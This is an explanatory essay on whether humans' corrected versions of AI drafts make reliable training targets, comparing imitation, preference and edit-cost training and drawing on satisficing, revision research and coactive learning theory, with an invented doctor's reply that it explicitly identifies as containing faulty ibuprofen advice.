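# Is a Human's Final Corrected Version a Trustworthy Target for Training AI?

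## How corrected drafts become training data

Post-editing means correcting a text that a machine has drafted. The term comes from translation, but people now post-edit in most places where they use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, doctors correct AI-written notes and replies to patients, and programmers correct AI-written code. Each correction produces a pair of texts: the draft and the final version, which is the text as the editor leaves it, even if nothing has changed. Developers collect these pairs and train later models on them, usually assuming that the final version is right, or close enough. But editors tire, run out of time and follow the draft in front of them, and two good editors often disagree.

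Take an invented case. A patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, writes to ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. An AI system drafts a reply for the doctor:

> Yes, ibuprofen is fine for your knee. Keep taking your 20 mg of lisinopril, and come in for your blood test in March.

This draft has three faults, where a fault is anything the editor would change if fully informed and given unlimited time. It gives the patient's dose as 20 mg instead of 10 mg, and it puts the blood test in March instead of May. It also says ibuprofen is fine, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, harm the kidneys. The doctor, between two appointments, corrects the dose and the month, then sends the reply with the machine's ibuprofen advice unchanged.

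### Three ways to learn from one edit

Each example consists of the model's input $x$ (the patient's message and the record), its draft $y$ and the final version $y'$. The model in training gives any text $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that wrote the drafts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways to learn from $n$ such examples.

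The simplest is imitation training, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. It makes the final versions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_i' \mid x_i)$$

The doctor's final version has 23 words, and 21 of them come from the draft. Imitation training raises the probability of all 23. So the model learns the right dose and the right month, but it also becomes more likely to repeat the draft's claim that ibuprofen is fine for people with high blood pressure.

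Comparison training uses the pair. The doctor turned $y$ into $y'$, so presumably $y'$ is better, and the model should learn to prefer it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this. It measures how much more probable a text has become since training began, $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and pushes this figure higher for the final version than for the draft:

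$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)\,]\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point (a larger $\beta$ means less drift). At the start, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, so both values of $r$ are zero and $\sigma$ gives one half. Training raises this value by making the final version more likely, relative to the draft, than it was at the start.

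A language model computes the probability of a text word by word, each word given the ones before it. The two replies are identical up to "Keep taking your", so everything before the dose, including the ibuprofen sentence, contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels. The pair trains the model to favor 10 over 20 without directly changing its advice on ibuprofen in either direction. This is better than training the model to repeat the faulty advice. Misra and colleagues recommend the comparison for cases like this, where the user has only partly improved the draft and it still falls some way short of the best reply.

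The remaining method ignores the wording of the final version and keeps only a number, the edit distance $c_i = \Delta(y_i, y_i')$, which counts the changes needed to get from draft to final version. The developer first fits a model $\hat f$ that predicts this number for a given draft, and then trains the drafting model to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2,\qquad \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\bar f(x,y)+\beta\,r(x,y)\bigr]$$

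The second term, with the same $r$ as in DPO, keeps the model near its starting point. The bar on $\bar f$ marks a deliberately pessimistic prediction, the largest edit that any model consistent with the data would predict, because $\hat f$ may be badly off for drafts unlike those already seen. Misra and colleagues analysed this method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it is hard to implement. Counted in words, the doctor's edit has a size of 2, or about 0.09 per word of draft. The same draft would have looked worse if a more careful doctor had also rewritten the ibuprofen sentence, and perfect if a doctor had sent it unchanged.

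The methods differ most when the human leaves the draft unchanged ($y' = y$). Imitation training makes every word of the draft more probable, the cost method records a cost of zero, the best possible score, and in DPO the two terms always cancel, so the model learns nothing from the example.

### What has to be true

Treating $y'$ as the right answer amounts to assuming that it has no faults, or too few to matter. That assumption breaks into four claims:

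1. The editor saw every fault.
2. The editor stopped only when nothing was worth changing.
3. Another draft would have led to an equally good text.
4. Another competent editor would have ended at an equivalent one.

The doctor's reply went out with bad advice in it, and the pair of texts doesn't show why. Perhaps the doctor missed the advice, or perhaps the doctor noticed it, thought a few tablets would do little harm, and let it go because a proper answer needed a phone call. Accepting something good enough instead of searching for the best is called satisficing, and it can be a sensible use of a doctor's time. But it leaves the same error in the training data as an oversight would.

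Even an editor who sees and repairs every fault may not reach a good text from every draft, because the draft also affects what the editor thinks the text should be. This effect is known as anchoring. If the draft had opened with "Please check with us before taking ibuprofen", the doctor would very probably have left that in, and the patient would have had better advice with no more effort from the doctor. If the draft had run to five paragraphs, a doctor repairing it sentence by sentence might never have considered that two sentences would do.

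Different editors can make equivalent corrections in different words. It does no harm if one doctor writes "in May" and a colleague writes "in about two months". But if one rules out ibuprofen and the colleague allows it for three days, the "right answer" depends on which of them was on duty.

The training methods depend on these claims to different degrees. Imitation requires all of them, because every word of the final version becomes a target. Comparison requires only that the final version be better than the draft, which is true of the doctor's reply even though it contains bad advice. Comparison can still fail when an editor spoils something that was correct. The cost method requires the amount of editing to track how bad the draft was, which is a rather odd assumption, since the doctor corrected a doubled dose by changing a single digit, while softening the tone of a paragraph can mean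 replacing half its words. Misra and colleagues prove what each method can recover under stated assumptions about the editor, and their results differ by method.

### The case for trusting the editor

There is still a good case for using the doctor's version as the target. A real patient needed an answer, the reply went out under the doctor's name, and the doctor has to deal with the consequences if the advice is bad. Misra and colleagues base their approach on this kind of incentive. They expect users' edits to be of reasonable quality because users need the result, whereas developers typically have to check the work of hired annotators.

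Recent reporting offers some support for that contrast. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for letting AI do their work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing between responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. These people mostly rated and reviewed responses instead of editing them, so their conduct is not direct evidence about editors. But it does show what can happen when the person giving feedback has no use for the result, unlike a doctor, who has little reason to sabotage a reply to a patient.

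The doctor also knows things no annotator could, such as the patient's history, what they discussed last month, and how the patient tends to take instructions. And correcting a draft takes less time than writing one, so the doctor can give more attention to the parts that need it.

Instead of using corrected drafts, a developer could show people two responses from a model and ask which is better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) object in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that the two may differ in dozens of ways and may both be poor, so the choice reveals little about what a good response looks like. An edited response differs from its original only where somebody thought a change was needed. The researchers hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, and experts who later compared versions largely preferred the writers' edits to the originals. This supports the claim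 that editing improves a draft, at least when professionals do it carefully, but it doesn't show how much the editors missed.

Another alternative is to pay experts to write answers from scratch, but they also overlook things, stop when the text seems good enough and disagree with one another. Nobody has a collection of texts written by fully informed people with unlimited time. Of the four claims, only the one about other drafts describes a problem specific to post-editing. The other three apply to human writing in general, and developers have long trained models on human writing with considerable success.

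### From translation to users' logs

Translation agencies had people correcting machine output long before chatbots existed. The corrected translations were an obvious choice for training data and for the reference (the text treated as the right answer) when scoring the next system. Language-model developers took up the idea later. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) applied it to AI-written clinical summaries. Its method aligns each edited summary with its draft word by word, then trains the model to make some words more probable and others less, so it falls between imitation and comparison.

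*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used edited responses in training Llama 3, a leading general-purpose model. Annotators chose the better of two responses and, for some prompts, then improved it. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Meta used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses. Annotators could edit a response by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what was wrong and having it revise its own work.

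By 2025 several developers had described similar routines. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere's annotators rated two responses to each prompt, then improved the better one unless the two tied or it already had the top rating. The rewrites became targets for imitation, a choice Cohere explained as a way "to ensure the highest completion quality", and they also went into preference pairs. A rewrite had to be good in its own right only as an imitation target, because a preference pair just requires one response to be better than the other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a process that can spread an editor's habits more widely. Annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, another model copied that style across further examples, and people checked the output.

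NVIDIA published the fullest account, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Editing was the last step of a process with several safeguards. Three to five annotators first commented on each response, and the team kept the three sets of comments that agreed best. It dropped responses that most annotators found perfect or not worth fixing. A separate group then edited the remaining responses, following the comments. This produced 14,461 responses with human edits, which NVIDIA used to train a model that revises other models' drafts.

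The safeguards did not work at first. In the early rounds, many editors ignored the comments and made whatever changes they thought were needed, so NVIDIA had those tasks redone. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good edits that replaced them lengthened the text slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect the editors' incentives, since deleting is easier than writing. They also found that a model trained to imitate the good edits often returned the draft unchanged, probably because human editors had kept most of the words. The design bears on the four claims because NVIDIA had other people find the faults first instead of relying on a lone editor to see them all, and it did not automatically accept the version an editor stopped at.

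A company that learns from its customers' edits has no such control. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), posted on 25 March, allows the company to train on data from individual users of its coding assistant Copilot from 24 April unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The data include "outputs accepted or modified by you", so code that a programmer accepted without careful review counts as well as code that a programmer fixed. GitHub said that training on data from Microsoft's employees had already raised acceptance rates in several languages. That is encouraging, but programmers may accept code in a hurry, so their acceptance doesn't show that the code was right. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, works closer to the cost method. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing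 versions of a model to users, observing how they respond and turning those responses into rewards.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), some of them from the medical AI company Abridge, examined real edits to notes that an AI system had drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. They had data from 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties. They call clinicians' edits "in theory, ideal supervision", for much the same reasons given above, but estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. Such changes may still be correct. In the invented example, suppose the doctor had added "your potassium was normal this morning" after a call from the laboratory. The sentence is true and helps the patient, but a model trained to imitate the reply without the information from the call is learning to make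 up laboratory results. The doctor's private knowledge is one of the best reasons to trust the final version as a reply to the patient, but it can also make that version worse training data. In experiments with simulated edits, Jeong and colleagues found that training on the raw final versions made models' summaries less faithful to the records.

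## Theory: when an editor stops

An editor can always read a text once more, so every final version depends partly on a decision to stop. According to one of the two main theories of such decisions, people stop when the result is good enough. According to the other, they stop when further improvement would not be worth the extra work. Both can describe a sensible editor, and both predict that some faults will remain.

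### Good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people know every option, rank the outcomes consistently and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do these calculations, or even could. He proposed a simpler model, in which a person sets an aspiration level, the lowest result that counts as satisfactory, then considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone who wants at least $15,000 for a house would accept $16,000 today, even though another buyer might offer $25,000 next week.

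The rule saves a great deal of thought. Simon roughly estimated that a chess player looking 16 moves ahead (eight by each side) faces about $10^{24}$ possible sequences, but needs to examine fewer than 100 when looking only for a clearly winning position. The research review *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the word "satisficing" to a second paper, from 1956, in which Simon showed that a creature with very limited mental powers could survive by following such a rule.

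There is some evidence that people do this. In a 2011 experiment that Artinger and colleagues describe, participants had to work out what each option was worth from a set of positive and negative numbers, and could change their choice at any time. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once an option exceeded their aspiration level. In another study, nearly all the used-car dealers adjusted their aspirations by starting with a high price and cutting it at fixed intervals until the car sold. But a price is much easier to compare with a standard than a letter to a patient is.

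Under Simon's rule, a person takes the first satisfactory option, so the order of the options matters. An editor correcting a machine's draft always sees the machine's version first. If it is good enough, the editor keeps it, even if they would have preferred another wording had they seen the two side by side. The draft therefore has an advantage even with an editor who isn't prone to anchoring.

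Simon also allowed separate aspiration levels for qualities that have no common scale. A doctor editing a reply might want every figure to match the record, a polite tone and no obviously dangerous advice. The reply has to meet all three standards but may barely meet some of them, so the final version can give exact doses while remaining vague about risks.

Simon suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, although a persistent person may look for new options instead. Given a poor draft, one editor may lower the standard while another throws the draft away and starts again. If standards shift this way, even one editor's final versions don't reflect a single standard.

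### Is another pass worth it?

Simon gave a more exact rule in an appendix. If the seller of the house knows how likely each offer is on every future day, the seller does best to accept any offer above the price they can expect by waiting. Simon doubted that real sellers know this, or that people know how much time, effort or money further searching will take. Still, later economists built a large theory of search on the same idea. For an editor, the equivalent rule is to make another pass only if the expected improvement is worth more than the time and effort it takes.

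Suppose a draft has 8 faults, and each pass finds half of the remaining faults. The editor thinks each fix is worth 3 minutes of work, and each pass takes 5 minutes.

| Pass | Faults found | Value of the fixes | Faults left | Worth it at a cost of 5? | Worth it at a cost of 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | no | no |

The editor stops after two passes, with 2 faults left. If tiredness raises the effort of a pass to 7, the editor stops after one pass and leaves 4 faults, twice as many, even though the draft and the editor's idea of a fault are the same.

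More generally, let $N$ be the number of faults left, $q$ the share that a pass finds, $v$ the value of each fix and $c$ the cost of a pass. Another pass gains $qvN$, so the editor stops as soon as

$$N < \frac{c}{qv}$$

With a cost of 5, the threshold is $5/(0.5 \times 3)$, or about 3.3 faults. A better draft can then lead to a worse final version. If an editor knows that a draft has only 3 faults, which is below the threshold, they will send it unread with all 3 still in it. The draft that began with 8 faults ends up with 2.

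Real editors don't know how many faults a draft contains. They can guess from their experience of the system that wrote it, or from the number of faults they found on the last pass. If each pass finds half the remaining faults, the number just found equals the number left. But an editor who skims will find few faults and may wrongly conclude that few remain.

The value of a fix also depends on whose interests are counted. The doctor thinks about one patient, but a developer who trains on the reply may spread its faults to thousands of others. If counting the developer's interest raised the value of a fix from 3 minutes to 12, it would be worth making four passes, which would leave half a fault on average. So an editor can stop at a reasonable point for the task and still leave a text that is too poor to train on.

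An editor who never considers whether another pass is worth the effort could produce exactly the same texts. Suppose an editor stops after any pass that finds 2 faults or fewer. Given the same draft, this editor finds 4 faults, then 2, and stops with 2 left. At the end of a long day, the same editor might raise the limit to 4 faults and stop after the first pass, with 4 left. Artinger and colleagues point out that outcomes alone can't show whether somebody used an aspiration level. Researchers also need to know what the person looked at, in what order, and what ended the search.

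### What unchanged text means

A change is fairly informative. The editor saw the passage and judged the new wording to be enough of an improvement to be worth the trouble, though the editor may have been wrong. Unchanged text is much harder to interpret, because it can mean any of these:

- The editor read the passage and approved it.
- The editor did not see what was wrong with it.
- The editor saw the fault but decided that it was not worth the effort of fixing.

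The explanations can overlap. In the worked example, the editor missed the last 2 faults only because a third pass was not worth making.

Unchanged text is still some evidence of quality. Suppose the draft in the example has 80 sentences and each of the 8 faults is in a different one, so 10% of the sentences are faulty. If the editor sent the draft unread, that figure would stay at 10%. After one pass, 4 of the 76 unchanged sentences would be faulty, or 5.3%, and after two passes, 2 of 74, or 2.7%. How much to trust an unchanged sentence therefore depends on how carefully somebody read it, which the draft and final version don't record.

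The effort needed to fix a fault also affects whether it stays in the final version. The doctor could correct the dose by changing one digit, but proper advice on ibuprofen needed a phone call. If doctors often weigh effort this way, their final versions will have the fewest faults where faults are easiest to fix.

### Noticing a fault

Research on how people write suggests that the worked example is too simple in assuming that each pass finds half the remaining faults, whatever they are. Linda Flower and John Hayes asked writers to think aloud as they worked, and in 1981 they published a model based on the transcripts. As Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers* explains, the model divides writing into planning, putting thoughts into words and reviewing, with a "monitor" to account for how writers switch between them. Hayes later dropped the monitor, but *Modeling and Remodeling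 Writing* (Hayes, 2012) lists among the model's lasting features the importance of the text produced so far, which in post-editing is a machine's output.

In 1987 Hayes, Flower and colleagues published a more detailed model of revision. It starts with the writer's idea of the task, often unspoken, which affects what kinds of problem the writer looks for. The writer then reads and evaluates the text, and may detect a problem, whether or not they can diagnose it. After that the writer can ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, revise the passage or rewrite it. So an editor can weigh the effort of fixing a fault only after noticing it. If the doctor took the task to be checking the reply against the patient's record, the wrong dose and month would stand out. The ibuprofen advice might not, because ibuprofen isn't in the record.

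Earlier models had described revision as what happens when writers notice a mismatch between what they meant and what they wrote. The 1987 model also covers people who revise somebody else's text, who have to judge it by general standards or by what they think its author intended. Having no intention of their own to compare the text with may be a disadvantage of post-editing. A doctor who answers the patient from scratch has to decide what to say about ibuprofen, but a doctor correcting a draft may never form an opinion on the question, and so has nothing to compare the machine's answer with.

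Detecting a problem is also easier than explaining it. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had 90 schoolchildren stop after each sentence they wrote, choose an evaluation from a list and give a reason. The children mostly chose suitable evaluations, but only the oldest group, the eighth-graders, gave good reasons on average. Professional editors are far better at this than children, but they still sometimes feel that a paragraph is wrong without knowing why, and then they may leave it alone or change the wrong thing.

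The amount of editing is not a good measure of skill either. Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte compared six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes, and the experts revised less than the advanced students did. The groups were small, and the writers were revising their own work. Still, an editor who changed little was not necessarily careless.

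### Separating wants from mistakes

A developer with enough edits might hope to work out what the doctor really wanted, and train on that instead of on the text. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a score to everything the person might do, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behavior $\pi$. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the result:

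$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

So the doctor's edits fit someone who wants safe replies and overlooked the ibuprofen advice, but they also fit someone who wants exactly the text that went out and never makes a mistake. They even fit someone who wants to harm patients but fails so consistently that the doses are right. Collecting more edits doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

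Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behavior doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" takes hardly more code than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, though their argument for this is informal. Reversing both the wants and the planner, which turns wants into actions, gives a person with the opposite goals and the same behavior, at almost no extra length.

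Treating the final version as the right answer assumes that the editor wanted exactly this text and made no mistakes. That explanation is simple and fits all the data, but nobody who has worked as an editor would believe it.

Even reasonable explanations of the same action can imply opposite goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

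They conclude that what is missing is "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These can't come from observation, but people use them all the time to judge one another and often agree, so the result is less bleak than it may sound. We can surely assume that doctors don't want to poison their patients, but that doesn't settle whether this doctor missed the ibuprofen advice or thought it would do little harm. A developer could ask the doctor, but the answers may not be reliable, since people report different values depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

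### A correction as a choice

One way forward is to state the assumptions openly and calculate what follows. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this for robots that learn from people, for example when somebody pushes a robot's arm onto a better path. They treat each correction as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. If $r(c)$ is the value of an option to the person, the probability of choosing it is

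$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The person is more likely to choose better options but sometimes makes mistakes. The constant $\beta$ controls how often this happens. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, the person always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a version of satisficing in which the person's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average.

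In this example, two explanations of the doctor's edit are equally likely at first: the doctor minds the ibuprofen advice, or the doctor doesn't. The values below are invented and account for the doctor's effort, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Option | Value if the doctor minds | Value if the doctor doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Send the draft unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the dose and the month | 2 | 2 |
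| Also rewrite the ibuprofen advice | 3 | 1 |

A doctor who minds would correct only the dose and the month 26% of the time, and a doctor who doesn't mind would do so 67% of the time. So an observer who sees this edit should raise the probability that the doctor doesn't mind from 50% to 72%.

But if the doctor never noticed that the ibuprofen advice was a problem, rewriting it was not one of the options. With only two options, both kinds of doctor would correct the dose and month 88% of the time, so the probability should stay at 50%. The evidence against the doctor came entirely from assuming that the doctor had considered a rewrite.

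*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. The paper then simulates people demonstrating routes across a grid to a robot that is wrong about which routes they could have chosen. The median loss was zero for every type of error tested, so a wrong assumption often does no harm. But some losses were large, and the worst came when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list also left out some options that the person did have. The results are only a rough guide to editing, because they come from demonstrations by simulated people who always chose the best option they had.

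Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed options may be wrong. They also describe a more cautious reading of a correction, in which the only options are the original and the improved version. It implies that the new version is probably better than the old one, and nothing about how it compares with versions the person never produced. With two options, their formula reduces to

$$P(y' \mid r, \{y, y'\}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y') - r(y)\,]\bigr)$$

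which has the same form as the quantity that DPO maximizes. Comparison training therefore doesn't need to assume that the doctor considered every possible reply.

The cautious reading ignores whatever the editor left alone, which can waste information. Jeon and colleagues mention a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. An untouched sentence can be informative in the same way, but only if the editor considered changing it. The choice of how to respond is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, and a doctor who edits a draft has decided not to discard it. So a developer learns more by recording which options the editor had, including starting again.

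The formula still treats mistakes as random. If one doctor in ten overlooks the ibuprofen advice, the other nine will outweigh the error. But if most doctors overlook it because the sentence sounds reassuring, the model will treat their shared mistake as a preference, and more data will only increase its confidence in that preference.

### Preferences that form during editing

All of this assumes that the doctor wants something definite and that the only difficulty is finding out what. Many psychologists doubt this. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the gamble they turned down. If people looked up a stored preference, choosing and pricing should give the same ranking. Slovic and others concluded that people partly construct their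 preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result.

Simon also argued in 1955 that people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some. Similarly, an editor may discover a preference for short replies only after cutting a long one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a case in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay, a full draft probably has some influence on what an editor comes to want from the text.

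This is a problem for defining a fault as anything a fully informed editor with unlimited time would change. Even with unlimited time, the editor could end up with different versions depending on the starting draft, the order in which they considered its problems, or what they had read that morning. Training on the final version would then teach the model one of several texts the editor could have been happy with. Comparison training would not avoid this problem, because the editor's preference between two versions might also depend on how they came up.

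But this has limits. A doctor who has the prescription on the screen will end up with 10 mg whatever the draft says and whatever order the questions come in. The same doctor might, however, settle on a sterner warning about ibuprofen on Monday than on Thursday, without making a mistake on either day.

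## Theory: what can be learned from imperfect corrections

Suppose a doctor has stable preferences about replies, and most of the doctor's edits improve the draft without making it perfect. A model can still learn to write almost perfect drafts from these edits if editors regularly close some share of the gap between the draft and the best text. It follows from the same mathematics that if every editor leaves the same fault alone, more edits of the same kind will not train the model to avoid it.

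### Better, but not the best

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied systems whose users return something better than the system offered, though not necessarily the best. Their examples include a person who corrects a machine translation of a wiki page and a customer who rents film B after a service recommended film A, though there may have been an even better film the customer never came across. They call learning from such responses coactive learning.

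In each round $t$ the system receives an input $x_t$ and shows a draft $y_t$, and the user returns a final version $y_t'$. The value of a text to the user is $U(x,y)$, which the system never sees, and $y_t^*$ is the text with the highest value. The system's average regret is the amount by which its drafts fall short of the best texts:

$$\text{REG}_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr]$$

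How fast regret can fall depends on how much the user improves each draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly α-informative if every edit closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft and the best text:

$$U(x_t,y_t')-U(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\bigl[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr],\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

Suppose the best reply to a patient is worth 100 points and the draft is worth 20. An editor with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 has to raise the draft to at least 40. If a later draft starts at 80, the editor only has to reach 85. The required improvement shrinks as drafts get better, but the editor must still improve every draft that isn't already perfect. Treating the final version as the right answer means assuming that $\alpha$ is 1.

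Real editors will sometimes do less than this, so Shivaswamy and Joachims add a slack term $\xi_t$, the amount by which an edit falls short of the requirement:

$$U(x_t,y_t')-U(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\bigl[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr]-\xi_t$$

If the editor improves the 20-point draft only to 35, the slack is 5. If the editor lowers it to 10, the slack is 30. With enough slack, the formula can describe any editor, so a guarantee based on it is useful only when the slack is small.

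### The preference perceptron

Their simplest learning method, the preference perceptron, describes each text by a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x,y)$. It assumes that the value of a text is a weighted sum of its features, $U(x,y)=w_*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where only the user's behavior gives any clue to the weights $w_*$. The method keeps its own weights and updates them like this:

1. Start with all weights at zero, $w_1=0$.
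2. For the input $x_t$, show the user the text with the highest score $w_t\cdot\phi(x_t,y)$.
3. Receive the final version $y_t'$.
4. Add the difference between the two texts' features to the weights: $w_{t+1}=w_t+\phi(x_t,y_t')-\phi(x_t,y_t)$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next input.

Suppose the system uses only two features, the number of wrong details in a reply and the number of safety warnings. The draft about ibuprofen has two wrong details (the dose and the month) and no warnings, so its features are $(2,0)$. The doctor's final version has $(0,0)$. Adding the difference, $(-2,0)$, to the starting weights of $(0,0)$ gives $(-2,0)$, so wrong details now count against a draft. The weight on warnings stays at zero because the doctor didn't add a warning. If another doctor later adds a warning to a reply with no wrong details, the weights become $(-2,1)$, and the system starts to favor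 replies with warnings. If a doctor returns a draft unchanged, the weights stay the same.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that for any $\alpha$ the average regret of this method obeys

$$\text{REG}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where no feature vector is longer than $R$, and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the length of the user's weight vector. The proof is short. Let $\Delta_t=\phi(x_t,y_t')-\phi(x_t,y_t)$ be the update in round $t$.

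1. The squared length of the weights after an update is $\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_t\rVert^2+2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t+\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$. The middle term is never positive, because the system showed the text with the highest score, and the last term is at most $(2R)^2$. So after $T$ rounds $\lVert w_{T+1}\rVert\le 2R\sqrt{T}$.
2. The final weights are the sum of all the updates. Multiplying them by the user's weights therefore gives the total improvement that the user made: $w_*\cdot w_{T+1}=\sum_t\,[U(x_t,y_t')-U(x_t,y_t)]$.
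3. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the total improvement is at most $2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$.
4. By the definition of slack, the total improvement is at least $\alpha$ times the total regret, minus the total slack. So $\alpha T\,\text{REG}_T-\sum_t\xi_t\le 2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$, and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

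The argument depends mostly on step 3. If users kept improving drafts by the same amount in every round, the total improvement would grow in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceed a limit that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. So the average improvement must shrink. If users always close a share $\alpha$ of the gap, the gap must shrink too.

The price of weaker edits is more rounds. Without slack, the bound guarantees an average regret of $\varepsilon$ after

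$$T=\left(\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

rounds. Because $\alpha$ is squared, halving it means four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ are both 1, for example, a guaranteed regret of 0.1 takes 1,600 rounds when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 6,400 when it is 0.25.

This is a worst case. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who reordered search results, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 led to more regret than an $\alpha$ of 1, but far less than ten times as much, since many edits were better than the minimum. They also prove that no method can do better than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general, even if the user returns the best text every time. So imperfect edits may slow learning a good deal, but they don't have to stop it.

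In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extend the result from weighted sums of features to any model that learns from pairs of texts, including large language models. In their bound, the model's accumulated errors in ranking the pairs replace the term with $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$, while the slack term is unchanged. Their algorithm learns from users' edits by DPO rather than imitation, because they consider an edited text "typically not a gold-standard example".

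### Do people improve on the draft?

The theory is only useful if people usually return something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with records of 16 undergraduates who had each used Google to answer ten questions. For each question, they took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked to the top, treating this new list as the student's correction. Five people then ranked the results by relevance. The new list was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. The rest were ties, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the list unchanged.

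About a third of the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third with the top two swapped. The corrections were reliable in these groups too, which is encouraging because a poor draft might have misled the students. But they were clicking on results that somebody else had written, which is different from editing a draft. The check also measured only whether the new list was better than the old one, not how close it came to the best, so it doesn't provide an estimate of $\alpha$.

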